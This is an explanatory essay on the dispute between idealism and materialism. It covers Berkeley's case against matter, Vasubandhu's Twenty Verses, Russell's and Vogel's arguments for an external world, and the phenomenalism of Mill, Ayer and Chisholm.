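# Idealism and Materialism: The Mind-Body Problem, Parsimony and the External World

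## What do idealism and materialism claim?

Materialism and idealism are opposed views about what reality consists of. Materialists hold that reality is fundamentally physical and that minds arise from physical things, while idealists hold that it is fundamentally mental and that the physical world arises from minds or their experiences. Dualists hold that the physical and the mental are equally fundamental. The dispute took its modern form in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and philosophers have not settled it.

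Suppose a woman in a park is looking at an oak. Light reflects off the leaves and enters her eyes, her brain responds, and she has an experience of green leaves and a rough trunk, seen from where she stands. All sides can accept this description, but they disagree about which parts of it are basic.

According to materialism, the basic facts are about the physical stuff that makes up the oak, the light and her brain, and those facts are enough to determine her experience. According to dualism, her experience of green is a further fact, which laws of nature may tie to her brain but which does not consist in anything her brain does. Substance dualists also think that the thing having the experience is non-physical, while property dualists think that it is a physical person with two kinds of properties. According to idealism, her experience, or something else mental, is basic, and the oak has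 to be derived from it.

How her experience relates to the oak and to her brain is an instance of the mind-body problem. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* (2019), the philosopher David Chalmers says a solution needs satisfactory theories of the physical world, of consciousness, and of how the two are related. It is hard to provide all three. Materialists can take their account of the physical world from physics, but many philosophers doubt that this account can explain consciousness. Dualists start with both the physical world and consciousness, and then have to explain how two such different things interact. Idealists start with experience and have to explain the oak. They may also have to explain the woman's own experience, if the minds they treat as basic are not human ones.

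### Two parallel theses

Chalmers defines materialism as the view that all concrete facts are physical or grounded in physical facts, and idealism as the view that all concrete facts are mental or grounded in mental facts. The word "concrete" excludes mathematical facts, so neither view has to explain in physical or mental terms why seven is prime. "Physicalism" is now mostly another name for materialism. As Daniel Stoljar recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word into philosophy in the 1930s for what was probably a thesis about language, and the difference in meaning has since disappeared.

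Grounding is the relation in which some facts hold in virtue of more basic ones. Facts that hold in virtue of nothing further are fundamental. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and if it is symmetrical, that is in virtue of where the dots are. A materialist thinks that the woman's experience is related to her brain, or to some larger part of the physical world, roughly as the symmetry is related to the dots.

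Philosophers used to define materialism with a weaker relation, supervenience. On this definition, materialism claims that no possible world could match ours in every physical respect and differ from it mentally. But as Stoljar explains, one thing can supervene on another and still be of a completely different nature. Wherever Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates, yet a set is nothing like a man. A dualist could likewise say that brain states necessitate experiences but are distinct from them, and the definition would wrongly classify that dualist as a materialist. Supervenience can also run in both directions. If every physical difference came with a mental difference and the reverse, defining both materialism and idealism by supervenience would make both true. "In virtue of" runs in only one direction, so the two views conflict when defined by it.

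Jessica Wilson objects that grounding leaves open much of what philosophers of mind want to know, such as whether the mental reduces to the physical and whether the mental causes anything. Her objection seems fair, but it concerns only how much the definition settles. Materialists who accept the definition still have to explain how brains ground experiences, and idealists who accept it still have to explain how experiences ground physical objects such as oaks.

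Stoljar separates two conceptions of "physical". On the first, a property is physical if it is the sort of property that physical theory describes. On the second, it is physical if it is the sort of property that rocks, planets and their constituents have. The two conceptions could classify a property differently if, as Bertrand Russell and several other philosophers have thought, physics describes only what things are disposed to do and not what they are like in themselves. If the inner nature of a rock then turned out to be mental, it would still count as physical on the second conception, and the most thoroughgoing idealist could pass as a materialist. To keep idealism and materialism distinct, "physical" has to mean something closer to "of the sort that physics describes".

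### The external world

External-world realism is the view that there is a physical world, governed by laws of physics, that does not depend on observers. Almost everyone takes it for granted. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller point out in *Realism about the external world* (2026) that materialism and dualism both imply realism, because both include an external material world. Materialists and dualists differ only on whether observers are also fundamental. Traditional idealists, in McQueen and Müller's account, reject realism. They hold that only observers are fundamental and that a shared physical world, if it exists at all, emerges from observers.

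Every idealist denies that the physical world is fundamental, but only some also deny that it exists independently of observers. The second denial is part of the best-known form of idealism, but it does not follow from the definition.

Chalmers calls the idealists who deny it anti-realists. They hold that physical facts consist in how things appear. The fact that there is an oak in the park, for example, consists in appearances of an oak in the park, or in closely related appearances. Including related appearances allows for error. If the woman hallucinates a second oak, her experience doesn't fit with her other experiences or with everyone else's, so the anti-realist need not accept that there is a second oak.

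Realist idealists think that the oak would exist even if nobody had ever looked at it, but that its inner nature is mental. Physics describes what mass does, such as how it affects motion, and a realist idealist proposes that the property playing this role is mental, perhaps some very simple kind of experience. How the oak appears to people in the park plays no special part in making it an oak. Chalmers admits that "realist idealism" may sound like an oxymoron, which he attributes to the habit of thinking only of anti-realist idealism. He also thinks that philosophers who say idealism was refuted long ago mean the anti-realist kind. If so, realist idealism has been tested less than anti-realist idealism, though that doesn't make it more plausible.

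The same habit affects the polling. David Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 6.63% accepted or leaned towards idealism about the external world, and 5.44% accepted or leaned towards scepticism. But the only other listed option was "non-skeptical realism", and a realist idealist could reasonably have picked either that or idealism. Chalmers had already apologised for the 2009 survey's use of the same wording, though he doubts that better wording would have raised idealism's share by much.

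Idealists also differ in how they argue. Many textbooks divide idealism itself into a metaphysical kind, about what exists, and an epistemological kind, about what we can know. Paul Guyer and Rolf-Peter Horstmann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015), prefer a distinction that they take from the British philosopher A. C. Ewing, who wrote in 1934. They treat idealism as a single metaphysical doctrine, that everything that exists is in some way mental, and sort the arguments for it instead:

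- A metaphysical argument starts from some general condition on existing and tries to show that only minds satisfy it. F. H. Bradley and J. M. E. McTaggart argued this way.
- An epistemological argument starts from some condition on being known and tries to show that only mental things satisfy it. Josiah Royce and Brand Blanshard argued this way.

George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher whom most people treat as the model idealist, did both. Sorting arguments rather than doctrines helps distinguish idealism from a much more modest claim, held by many twentieth-century philosophers, that we always know the world from within some point of view or web of beliefs. Guyer and Horstmann explain that getting from this claim to idealism requires a further premise, that knowledge must match its object in structure and can do so only if the object is itself mental. Someone who rejects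 that premise can agree that all knowledge is from a point of view and remain a materialist.

Chalmers observes that anti-realists tend to reach idealism through worries about knowledge, while realist idealists tend to reach it through questions about what minds and matter are. Berkeley's case shows that this is only a tendency.

### Whose minds?

Idealists can disagree about whose mental facts are fundamental. Chalmers sorts their answers by the size of the minds involved. The answers differ most clearly in how they account for a tree that nobody is looking at.

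Macro-idealists hold that minds like ours are fundamental. Berkeley is the usual example. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he considered the objection that his principles imply the trees in a garden exist only while somebody is there to perceive them. He answered that some other spirit may perceive them when we do not, and that by existence in the mind he meant all minds, not any particular one. Those minds include God's, so Berkeley is a pure macro-idealist only "before God enters his picture", as Chalmers puts it. Macro-idealists who want to do without God usually turn to phenomenalism, the view that facts about physical objects are facts about actual and possible experiences. On this view, the existence of an unseen oak in a park amounts to the fact that anyone who went there would have oak-experiences.

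Micro-idealists hold that the minds of the smallest physical entities are fundamental. On this view, the oak is there at night because its quarks and electrons, or whatever entities physics finally identifies as the smallest, are there, and each has some minimal mental life. G. W. Leibniz held a similar view about monads, simple mind-like substances that ground everything else, although some of his monads are much more sophisticated than an electron's mind would be. Micro-idealism is a strict form of panpsychism, the view that some fundamental physical things have mental states. Unlike most panpsychists, micro-idealists deny that these things also have non-mental properties. Chalmers knows of no philosopher who is firmly committed to micro-idealism.

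Cosmic idealists hold that a single mind, that of the whole universe, is fundamental, and that the oak is some part or aspect of that mind's experience. Bradley leaned this way and held a form of absolute idealism, the nineteenth-century view that reality is a single spiritual whole. The mind need not be God's. Helen Yetter-Chappell argues in *The View from Everywhere* (2025) that something outside us has to sustain objects while we are not perceiving them, but that it need not be a god in any recognisable sense.

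None of the historical figures fits the classification perfectly, and Martin Korth, in *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, takes this as evidence that idealists shouldn't be sorted by the size of their fundamental minds. Many older idealists, he argues, wanted to account for things like goodness and numbers, which are not in space, and they thought space itself emerges from a non-spatial reality. It makes little sense to ask whether the fundamental minds in such a view are small, medium or large. Korth's examples make this hard to dispute as history, but he more or less grants that it is a weaker objection to using the classification for the mind-body problem. Anyone who hopes to explain the woman's experience through other minds has to say how those minds relate to hers, and the difficulty depends on whether there is one such mind or trillions.

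### Kant, sceptics and solipsists

Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism is not idealism in this sense, because Kant insisted that things in themselves exist independently of how we represent them, even though he took space and time to be features of our minds. Scholars disagree about how to read him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* describes some who read him as a phenomenalist close to Berkeley and others who think his transcendental idealism is not a metaphysical theory.

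Idealists make a positive claim about what exists, though people often mistake them for sceptics, who doubt that we can know what the world is like. The German philosopher Christian Wolff, who seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a label for a type of theory, grouped idealists with materialists and dualists because they all make such a claim, whereas his sceptics refuse to defend any. Berkeley had no doubt that the things he saw and touched were real, and wrote that "the only thing whose existence we deny" is what philosophers call matter. He blamed scepticism on his opponents, arguing that if real things lie behind our perceptions, we can never check that the two agree. On his view, the woman in the park knows that there is an oak in front of her.

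Solipsists recognise no mind but their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* prefers a stricter version, in which they cannot attach any meaning to the idea of someone else's experience. A solipsist of this kind is an idealist, but very few idealists are solipsists. Berkeley thought that we know other minds by reasoning, and cosmic idealists are committed from the start to a mind other than their own. Solipsism is a real threat to philosophers who begin from their own experience and try to work outwards, but these include the dualist René Descartes, so the problem is not specific to idealism.

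One reason to do without matter is Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs to explain the facts. Materialists and idealists can both use it against dualists, who posit two fundamental kinds of fact instead of one. Idealists have also used it to argue that if our experiences could occur in the same order without a material world, then matter is an unnecessary posit. Berkeley argued this, and also made the stronger claim that talk of matter is meaningless.

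## Is matter superfluous or meaningless?

Berkeley's two claims need separate treatment. If matter is superfluous, it might still exist, but we would not need it to explain anything. If talk of matter is meaningless, it makes no sense to ask whether matter exists or whether we need it. Berkeley argued for both claims in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (the *Principles*) and again in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), where Philonous speaks for Berkeley and Hylas defends matter until he gives up.

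Berkeley used "matter" to mean an unthinking substance that has size, shape and motion and would exist even if no mind did. As Lisa Downing explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, he called anyone who believed in matter a materialist, including dualists such as Descartes and John Locke. He took real things such as tables and trees to be collections of "ideas", his word for whatever we immediately perceive. An apple, for example, is a colour, taste, smell, shape and texture that we have found together (§1). He wrote that for such things, to be is to be perceived, a phrase that G. E. Moore attacked two centuries later.

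In section 4 of the *Principles*, Berkeley argues briefly that houses and mountains are ideas, because we perceive them and we perceive only ideas. Downing notes that Descartes and Locke could obviously reply that we perceive ideas directly and material things only indirectly, through the ideas that represent them. Berkeley spends much of the book attacking this reply.

### The case that we do not need matter

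In sections 18 to 20, Berkeley grants for the sake of argument that matter is possible, and asks what reason anyone has to believe in it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We could know about bodies outside the mind only by sense or by reason.
2. The senses acquaint us only with our own ideas, so they cannot tell us that anything exists unperceived.
3. Reason would have to infer bodies from ideas. But dreams and delirium show that we can have ideas without bodies that resemble them, so we might have all our present ideas, in the same order, without any bodies.
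4. Bodies might still be probable if they made it easier to explain how our ideas come about.
5. Materialists admit that they do not understand how a body could act on a mind, so bodies do not make this easier.
6. We therefore have no reason to believe in bodies, and anyone who does believe in them has to suppose that God created countless useless things.

Dreams alone don't establish step 3. A woman who dreams of an oak has no oak in front of her, but if materialists are right she does have a brain, and she has probably seen trees before. Her dream shows that an experience can occur without the object it seems to be of, but not that experiences could occur without any bodies at all. To show that, Berkeley asks the reader in §20 to suppose an intelligence that has the same ideas as the reader, in the same order, with no bodies around it. He says that no one can deny this is possible. Descartes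 and Locke could not easily have denied it, but many present-day materialists would. Graham Oppy, in *Against Idealism*, prefers a view on which being conscious just is undergoing certain neural processes, which would make the bodiless intelligence impossible.

In Berkeley's Second Dialogue, Hylas suggests that traces in the brain cause our ideas, and Philonous asks whether the brain is something we can perceive. If it is, he argues, then it is itself a collection of ideas, and it would be strange for one idea to cause all the others. This reply works only if §4 has already shown that perceptible things are ideas.

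Even if step 3 is right, it shows only that our experience doesn't prove there are bodies. Experience could still be good evidence for them. The bodiless intelligence would have the same evidence as an embodied person and would draw a false conclusion from it, as people sometimes do from good evidence. Berkeley seems to have seen this, since he went on to ask whether bodies are at least the best explanation of our ideas.

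His answer in step 5 was fair to his opponents. Locke wrote that motion, as far as we can conceive, produces only motion, and that when bodies give us pain or the idea of a colour we have to attribute it to God's "good Pleasure". Descartes gave Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia no satisfactory account of how mind and body interact. But a cause can explain an effect even if nobody knows how it produces that effect. People explained the tides by the moon long before anyone could say how the moon moves water. Downing gives the example of a chair in an office. Its owner has a chair-experience whenever she comes in, and so does her colleague. The natural explanation is that one chair has been there all along, and they can accept this without any theory of how chairs affect minds.

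Berkeley responds in §50 of the *Principles* that to explain phenomena is only to show why we have certain ideas on certain occasions. He says scientists do this with shape and motion, which he takes to be ideas, and never with a material substance behind them. Step 5 therefore depends on whether regularities among ideas are enough of an explanation or must themselves be explained by something outside the mind.

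Inferring that matter doesn't exist because it isn't needed has a different problem, which is that having no reason to believe in matter is not a reason to believe that there is none. Similarly, someone with no reason to think that the number of stars is even should not conclude that it is odd. Section 19 itself concludes only that belief in bodies is "a very precarious opinion". When Hylas runs out of reasons in the First Dialogue, he says that matter is at least possible and that he will go on believing in it, and Philonous replies that the burden of proof is on whoever affirms something. That may be a good reason to stop believing in matter, but not to deny that it exists.

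Lack of evidence counts against a thing's existence when we would expect evidence if it existed, as with an elephant in the room. But matter as Berkeley describes it would make no difference to what we perceive, so we should expect to find no sign of it whether it exists or not. He could appeal to Ockham's razor instead, if simplicity is a guide to truth, but he relied mostly on the theological assumption that God makes nothing in vain. In §53 he used this assumption against philosophers who believed in matter but thought that God is the only real cause. The argument is strong against them but gives an atheist no reason to reject matter.

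In the Third Dialogue, Philonous says he denies matter because the notion of it is inconsistent, not merely because he has no notion of it. So Berkeley's denial of matter, as opposed to his doubts about its usefulness, rests mainly on his second claim.

### The case that "matter" means nothing

Berkeley said both that the notion of matter is contradictory and that it is empty. In the Second Dialogue, these complaints apply to different uses of the word. Whenever Hylas gives "matter" a definite sense, Philonous finds a contradiction in it. When Hylas retreats to matter in some unknown sense, there is no contradiction because he hasn't said anything. Berkeley adds in section 79 of the Principles that you can even say twice two is seven without contradiction, provided you don't use the words in their usual meaning.

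The main argument for a contradiction is in §8, where Berkeley answers the claim that ideas are copies of things outside the mind by saying that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If we can perceive the supposed originals, they are ideas. If we can't, it makes no sense to claim that a colour resembles something invisible. A materialist then couldn't describe matter as having size or shape, since the size and shape we are acquainted with belong to ideas.

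Downing finds the nearest thing to a defence of this principle in Berkeley's early notebooks, where he wrote that we cannot call two things alike or unlike until we have compared them. A mind can compare only its own ideas, so nobody can justifiably assert that an idea resembles matter. This defence seems too weak, because two coins in different safes may be alike even if no one ever compares them. At most, it shows that we cannot check whether an idea resembles matter. *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism* argues that Berkeley meant the principle as a premise in a metaphysical argument that matter cannot have anything like the qualities we perceive, not as a point about what we can check. This reading suits Berkeley's conclusion better, but it means the notebook remark gives the principle even less support.

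A materialist could also reject the assumption, which *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* finds in §8, that ideas represent things by resembling them. Perhaps an idea represents an oak because oaks cause ideas of that sort. Downing points out that §19 is a problem for this proposal too, since Berkeley's opponents could not explain how bodies cause ideas. Or perhaps ideas resemble things in structure. A score resembles a melody in the order of its notes, although ink on paper makes no sound. Berkeley could reply that we perceive both the score and the melody, but the example still shows that two things can be alike without sharing any quality that we sense.

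Locke and others already held that colours and tastes exist only in the mind, and that matter has only size, shape, motion and the like. They argued that heat is only in the mind because the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. Berkeley replied that, by the same reasoning, size and shape must be only in the mind too, since they vary with the viewer's position. He admitted that this doesn't prove that there is no size outside the mind, only that the senses don't tell us which size is the true one (§15). He relied more on the claim that no one can conceive of a body that has size and motion but no colour or other sensible quality (§10).

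Berkeley's opponents also described matter as a substratum, something that supports qualities such as size and shape. In §§16 and 17, he asked what "support" could mean here, since matter does not hold up size as pillars hold up a building. In the First Dialogue, Philonous argues that if matter were spread out underneath the qualities, it would need a size of its own, because only something with size can be spread out. That size would need another substratum to support it, and so on without end. Berkeley thought that a die is nothing distinct from its hardness, size and squareness (§49). He said that people who define matter as something that neither acts, nor perceives, nor has any location are using "matter" as others use "nothing" (§80).

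These arguments seem good against a featureless support, but materialists don't need one. They can agree that a die is just a bundle of qualities and add that the bundle goes on existing when nobody perceives it. To rule this out, Berkeley has to return to his claim that the qualities are ideas.

Hylas's best objection comes in the Third Dialogue. Berkeley held that ideas are passive and so cannot resemble an active mind, so we have no idea of minds, just as we have none of matter. Hylas concludes that Philonous must "either admit Matter or reject Spirit". Philonous replies that he is directly aware of himself as a thing that thinks and wills, and that the notion of such a thing is consistent. When Hylas suggests that Philonous may be only a system of floating ideas, Philonous answers that the same self perceives both colours and sounds, whereas a colour cannot perceive a sound. This reply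 depends on what people find when they look inward. Someone who finds thoughts and feelings but no further self that has them will think that mental substance is as empty a notion as material substance.

### The master argument

In §22, Berkeley offers to give up his whole case if you can so much as conceive of a body existing outside any mind. In §23, he grants that you can easily imagine trees in a park with nobody there, but replies that you are thinking of the trees all the while. To meet his challenge, you would have to conceive of them "existing unconceived", which is a contradiction. Commentators call this the master argument, and they disagree about whether Berkeley meant it to prove that matter is impossible or only to disarm the objection that we can easily conceive of it.

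Downing takes the standard reply from George Pitcher, who distinguished what we conceive *with* from what we conceive *of*. A woman who imagines an oak alone on a hill does so with a thought in her mind, but she imagines an oak that nobody is thinking about. The oak doesn't have to be in her mind too, just as a photograph of an empty room doesn't have to show the photographer. She cannot truly say "I am thinking of this oak and nobody is thinking of it", but that doesn't make such an oak impossible, any more than silence is impossible because nobody can truly say aloud "I am silent".

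Kenneth Winkler reads Berkeley more charitably, as arguing that we cannot represent what it is for something to be unconceived because we could never experience it. Downing considers this argument more promising, but points out that it assumes the theory that we directly perceive only ideas. Someone who rejected that theory in §4 has no new reason to accept it here.

Oppy objects that the master argument would rule out too much. God's ideas are no more in our minds than material objects are, so if the argument counts against material objects, it counts equally against God's ideas. It would also count against God and other people, since we have no more direct access to them than to material objects.

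Berkeley has a partial answer. God's idea of an oak is in God's mind, so thinking of it doesn't mean thinking of something that nobody conceives. In §§145 to 147 of the *Principles*, he also says that we infer that other people exist from their effects on our ideas, and that we know God at least as well as we know them, because God's effects are far more numerous.

But this answer doesn't rescue the master argument. If I can't conceive of something that no one is conceiving, then by the same reasoning I can't conceive of something that *I* am not conceiving, and I should conclude that everything depends on my own mind. Berkeley would surely reply that he can think about God's ideas without making them his own. But then the woman can think about an unperceived oak without making it hers. I don't see how he can accept the first and reject the second, so Oppy's objection looks decisive.

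Oppy also argues more generally that neither side can show that the other's view is contradictory. Suppose that idealists are right and that God's mind contains a complete representation of the universe that matches the scientific account of its history. If we remove God and all the other minds but keep the history, including the conscious organisms in it, we are left with a consistent account that a materialist could accept. Idealists will object that the history could not be true without minds to support it, but that objection doesn't reveal a contradiction. Oppy thinks that idealism is consistent too, so we have to choose between the two views on other grounds.

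### What God does in matter's place

Having removed matter, Berkeley still needed a cause for our ideas, and he argued in §§25 to 29 that it must be a mind. When we examine our ideas we find no power in them, so they cannot cause one another, and no bodies exist to cause them. A perceiver can imagine whatever she likes, but when she opens her eyes in daylight she cannot choose what to see, so some other mind must be giving her these ideas. Their order shows that this mind is wise and good. On his account, the laws of nature are the rules by which God produces ideas in us (§30), and real things differ from imaginary ones in being more vivid, more orderly and less dependent on our will (§33).

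Berkeley's view is clearly more parsimonious than Descartes's or Locke's, since they believed in both God and matter and he kept only God. For someone who doesn't already believe in God, it replaces matter with God, and any gain in parsimony depends on how much God's mind has to contain. In Oppy's version of idealism, God's representation matches the whole scientific account of the universe from the Big Bang onwards, so every leaf in the materialist's world has a counterpart in God's mind. Berkeley came close to allowing this. In §71 he considered the proposal that God follows certain ideas of his own in producing ours, as a musician follows notes that the audience cannot see. He called the proposal extravagant, but in §76 he declined to dispute whether God has such ideas, or even whether we may call them "matter". Berkeley therefore removes one kind of thing, unthinking substance, but perhaps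 not much of the detail in the materialist's world.

It is also doubtful that God meets the standard that Berkeley set for matter in step 5. Philonous finds it easy to understand how a being with knowledge and will could produce ideas, and Berkeley's evidence is that we can call up images in our own minds at will (§28). But God would have to produce ideas in *other* minds, and we have no experience of doing that. Berkeley himself says in §147 that a person's will can only move their own limbs, and that God makes the movement produce ideas in anyone else. So how God gives us ideas seems about as mysterious as how bodies would.

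Berkeley also had to answer his own charge of uselessness. If God directly causes every movement of a watch's hands, why does the watch need springs and wheels, and why does mending them put it right (§60)? He replied that God chooses to act by general laws, and that hidden parts are necessary for producing things in a lawful way, even though they cause nothing. He also held that ideas are signs. The fire I see is a warning of the pain I feel when I approach, not its cause. Ideas combine into mechanisms, as letters combine into words, so that a few can signify a great deal (§65). This gives the parts of a watch a use, but it works less well for structures that no one could observe before there were microscopes, since nobody could read them as signs.

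Oppy thinks that idealists can hardly avoid positing such a supernatural mind, because without one they cannot explain what people experience or why their experiences agree. Some of Berkeley's remarks suggest an alternative. As Kodaj (2015) points out in *A defense of idealism*, they seem to reduce physical facts to facts about what we do or would perceive. In §58, for example, Berkeley treats the question of whether the earth moves as the question of whether we would see it move among the planets from a suitable position. Phenomenalists later developed this idea without God.

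### Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses*

Long before Berkeley, the Indian Buddhist Vasubandhu, who probably lived in the fourth and early fifth centuries, argued that experience does not require external objects. He did so in the *Twenty Verses*, a foundational text of the Yogācāra school. Kellner and Taber (2014) outline its argument in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*. The work begins with a scriptural statement that the world is mere cognition, and with the observation that people sometimes see things that do not exist, such as hairs floating before their eyes. Vasubandhu then argues that physical objects are not needed to explain why experiences occur at particular times and places, or why people in the same place see the same things, since dreams too have particular settings. Next he argues that nothing the Buddha taught implies such objects, and that perception does not establish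 them. Along the way he tries to show that physical objects make no sense, whether as single atoms, collections of atoms or wholes.

Some scholars, including Mark Siderits, read this as an argument from economy, on which we should not posit external objects if we can account for experience without them. That would put Vasubandhu close to §§18 to 20 of the *Principles*. Others deny that he was a metaphysical idealist. Richard Hayes, following the earlier scholar Hall, thinks that Vasubandhu found external objects "logically superfluous" and was giving practical advice to stop at the experience and suspend judgement about what is behind it. Claus Oetke points out that even if no material bodies are objects of our experience, there could still be material bodies that we do not experience, and that Vasubandhu never supplies a premise to exclude them.

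Kellner and Taber concede that the *Twenty Verses* does not deny matter outright, and that Berkeley attacks it much more directly. They observe that if Vasubandhu had wanted to rest his case on the impossibility of physical objects, he would not have needed to show first that experience can occur without them. But they defend the idealist reading by comparing the work with his argument elsewhere that there is no self because perception, inference and scripture give no evidence of one. They find the same pattern in the *Twenty Verses*, with the conclusion left for the reader to draw. Hillis, in *An introduction and translation of Vinitadeva's explanation of the first ten verses*, goes further and holds that Vasubandhu categorically rejects external objects. Although the wording of the *Twenty Verses* does not settle the question, the idealist reading seems more likely to me, partly because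 later Buddhists and their Brahmin critics both understood the school that way.

On Kellner and Taber's reading, Vasubandhu, like Berkeley, has to get from a lack of evidence for external objects to the conclusion that they don't exist. Indian philosophers often accepted "because it is not apprehended" as a reason for denying that something exists, and Dharmakīrti later recognised it as one of three valid kinds of reason. But it is a good reason only for things we would expect to apprehend if they existed, and whether external objects are like that is part of the dispute.

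Vasubandhu's successors also needed something to replace matter, and they appealed to a "store-consciousness", which holds seeds from which the objects of our experience develop. This view doesn't need Berkeley's God, but if each person's experience grows from their own seeds, it is hard to see why two people looking at the same spot should both see an oak.

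## Does the order in experience require an external world?

Berkeley and Vasubandhu argued that our experiences could occur without external objects. A realist can grant this and still ask why experiences are so orderly. A woman who walks round an oak, for example, sees one side of the trunk and then the next. Realists infer that external objects exist, because such objects would explain this order better than anything else would.

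### Russell's cat

The best-known version of this argument is Russell's, in *The Existence of Matter*, the second chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell asks whether sense-data, his name for the colours, shapes and sensations of hardness that we are immediately aware of, are signs of anything further. He points out that appealing to other people to show that they are begs the question. The appeal is that ten diners see slightly different things, but it seems absurd to deny that they see the same tablecloth, so there must be something public behind their private sense-data. If I doubt that there are external objects, however, I can't use the other nine diners as evidence, because I know of them only through more sights and sounds.

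The evidence therefore has to come from one person's own experience, and Russell's example is a cat. It appears in one part of the room and later in another. If it is an animal, it walked across the space between, but if it is only a set of sense-data, it was never anywhere that he didn't see it, so it must have stopped existing in one place and started again in another. It also gets hungry between meals, which would be odd if it didn't exist when he wasn't looking. In fact, a cat made only of sense-data could not be hungry at all, since the only hunger Russell can sense is his own. Patches of colour, he says, are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football". He thinks the difficulty is greater still with people, whose words we can hardly help hearing as expressions of thought.

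Russell admits that there is no contradiction in supposing that all of life is a dream. He claims only that this is a less simple account of the facts, and adds that we can more or less explain actual dreams scientifically if we assume a physical world. He calls the argument "less strong than we could wish" but supports it by adding that we believe in external objects by instinct. He sees no good reason to abandon this belief, since it causes no difficulties and helps to systematise our experience.

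The cat example is a stronger argument against solipsism than against idealism. Berkeley could allow that the cat has a mind and really feels hunger, so its hunger is evidence for other minds rather than for matter. He could explain where the cat turns up by appealing to God's regular habits. But an idealist who does without God still has to explain what the cat was while it crossed the room unseen.

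### Vogel's argument from space

Russell doesn't explain why a rival hypothesis couldn't be just as simple as the ordinary one. A sceptic could keep the realist's whole story but replace each object in it with something else that has the same effects. Jonathan Vogel answers this sceptic in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). His main example, as Hasan (2018) explains in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, is a computer that produces all our experiences and has a file for every physical object. Each file causes the experiences that the real object would have caused. Where a realist says that wind from the window moved a sheet of paper, the sceptic says that a "wind" file activated a "paper" file. The two stories have the same causal structure, so they seem to explain our experience equally well.

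Vogel replies that the realist can explain some of this order without extra assumptions, because objects in space have to obey certain rules. Two stones, for example, cannot be in the same place at once. In the computer, location is replaced by some other property of a file, such as a magnetic state of the disc, which any number of files could share. To give us the experiences we have, the computer must follow a rule that no two stone files ever share that property. This rule could have been different, so the sceptic has to accept it as an additional basic fact, which the realist doesn't need.

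The stones may be a poor example. If they consist of particles, what keeps them apart may be forces between the particles, which could also have been different. In later work Vogel used the triangle inequality, the principle that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two sides together. If an oak is 30 metres from a pond and the pond is 40 metres from a gate, the oak cannot be more than 70 metres from the gate. This holds in the standard non-Euclidean geometries as well as in Euclid's, so a realist needs to say only that the three things are in space. A computer that stores three numbers in place of the distances could store 30, 40 and 500 unless a further rule prevented it.

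Hasan thinks this argument works against a computer but not against a deceiver with a mind. If a demon imagines a spatial world in detail and gives us experiences to match, the places it imagines will obey the triangle inequality, since otherwise it would not be imagining space. Kevin McCain replies on Vogel's behalf that the demon must also choose this plan and stick to it. Hasan answers that the realist has to accept parallel facts, since the physical world happens to have a certain layout and to keep it. This exchange matters for idealism because Berkeley's God is much more like Hasan's demon than like Vogel's computer.

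Hasan's own argument for realism relies on perspective. A coin looks like an ellipse from most positions, and like a circle or a line from only a few. You can't infer much from one glimpse of an ellipse, since an egg could look the same, but few shapes would produce the whole series of glimpses you get by moving around. Similarly, from a train window, nearby bushes rush past while a distant barn hardly seems to move. You can explain all the different speeds by supposing you are moving past things at different distances. Realists use the same geometry in every such case. Defenders of the computer hypothesis could instead link each file and position to each experience separately, but that explanation would be very piecemeal.

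The sceptic could say that the computer calculates the views from a stored model of a spatial world. Laurence BonJour replies that such proposals succeed only if a physical world would have explained our experience and something also successfully imitates such a world, while realism needs only the first condition. But he saw that this may not count against an explanation that appeals to God, who could hardly fail at the imitation. These arguments seem to give realism an advantage over the computer hypothesis, but much less of one over Berkeley's idealism.

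### Phenomenalism from Mill to Ayer

Phenomenalists try to do without matter, demons and God. John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), defined matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation". Sensations come and go, but the possibilities of having them remain. These possibilities also change when nobody is perceiving anything. If a fire burns out while the household is asleep, nobody can feel warmth from it any longer. Mill thought this is why we mistake the possibilities for independent things that cause our sensations. On his view, Russell's cat crossed the room in the sense that anyone who had looked at the right moment would have seen it halfway across.

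In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that sentences about tables can be translated into sentences about actual and possible sense-experiences. Chalmers calls this thesis about language semantic phenomenalism, and distinguishes it from the metaphysical thesis that facts about possible experiences ground physical facts. You could accept either without the other. Even the metaphysical thesis amounts to idealism only if facts about possible experiences ground all other facts and are not themselves grounded in something unknown. Chalmers adds that this would be a slightly qualified idealism, because the basic facts would include what people *would* experience as well as what they do experience.

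Nobody managed to produce the translations. By 1940 Ayer had accepted that no finite set of statements about sense-data could entail a statement about a material thing, since later experience might always count against it. In "The Problem of Empiricism" (1948), Roderick Chisholm argued that the entailment fails in the other direction too. Applied to the oak, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "there is an oak in front of her" entails "if she seems to open her eyes, she will have an oak-experience".
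2. Adding a premise never cancels an entailment. So the first statement, together with any other, must still entail the second.
3. Add the statement "a drug has stopped her optic nerves from working". This is consistent with there being an oak in front of her.
4. The two statements together do not entail that she will have an oak-experience. If anything, they suggest that she won't.
5. So "there is an oak in front of her" never entailed it.

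Adding the condition that her eyes and nerves are working and the light is good does not solve the problem, because eyes, nerves and light are physical things. The phenomenalist has to translate statements about them too, and those translations will need conditions of their own. Chisholm's target, C. I. Lewis, had said only that the experience would follow "in all probability". This weaker claim faces the same difficulty, because the probability of the experience also depends on the state of her nerves.

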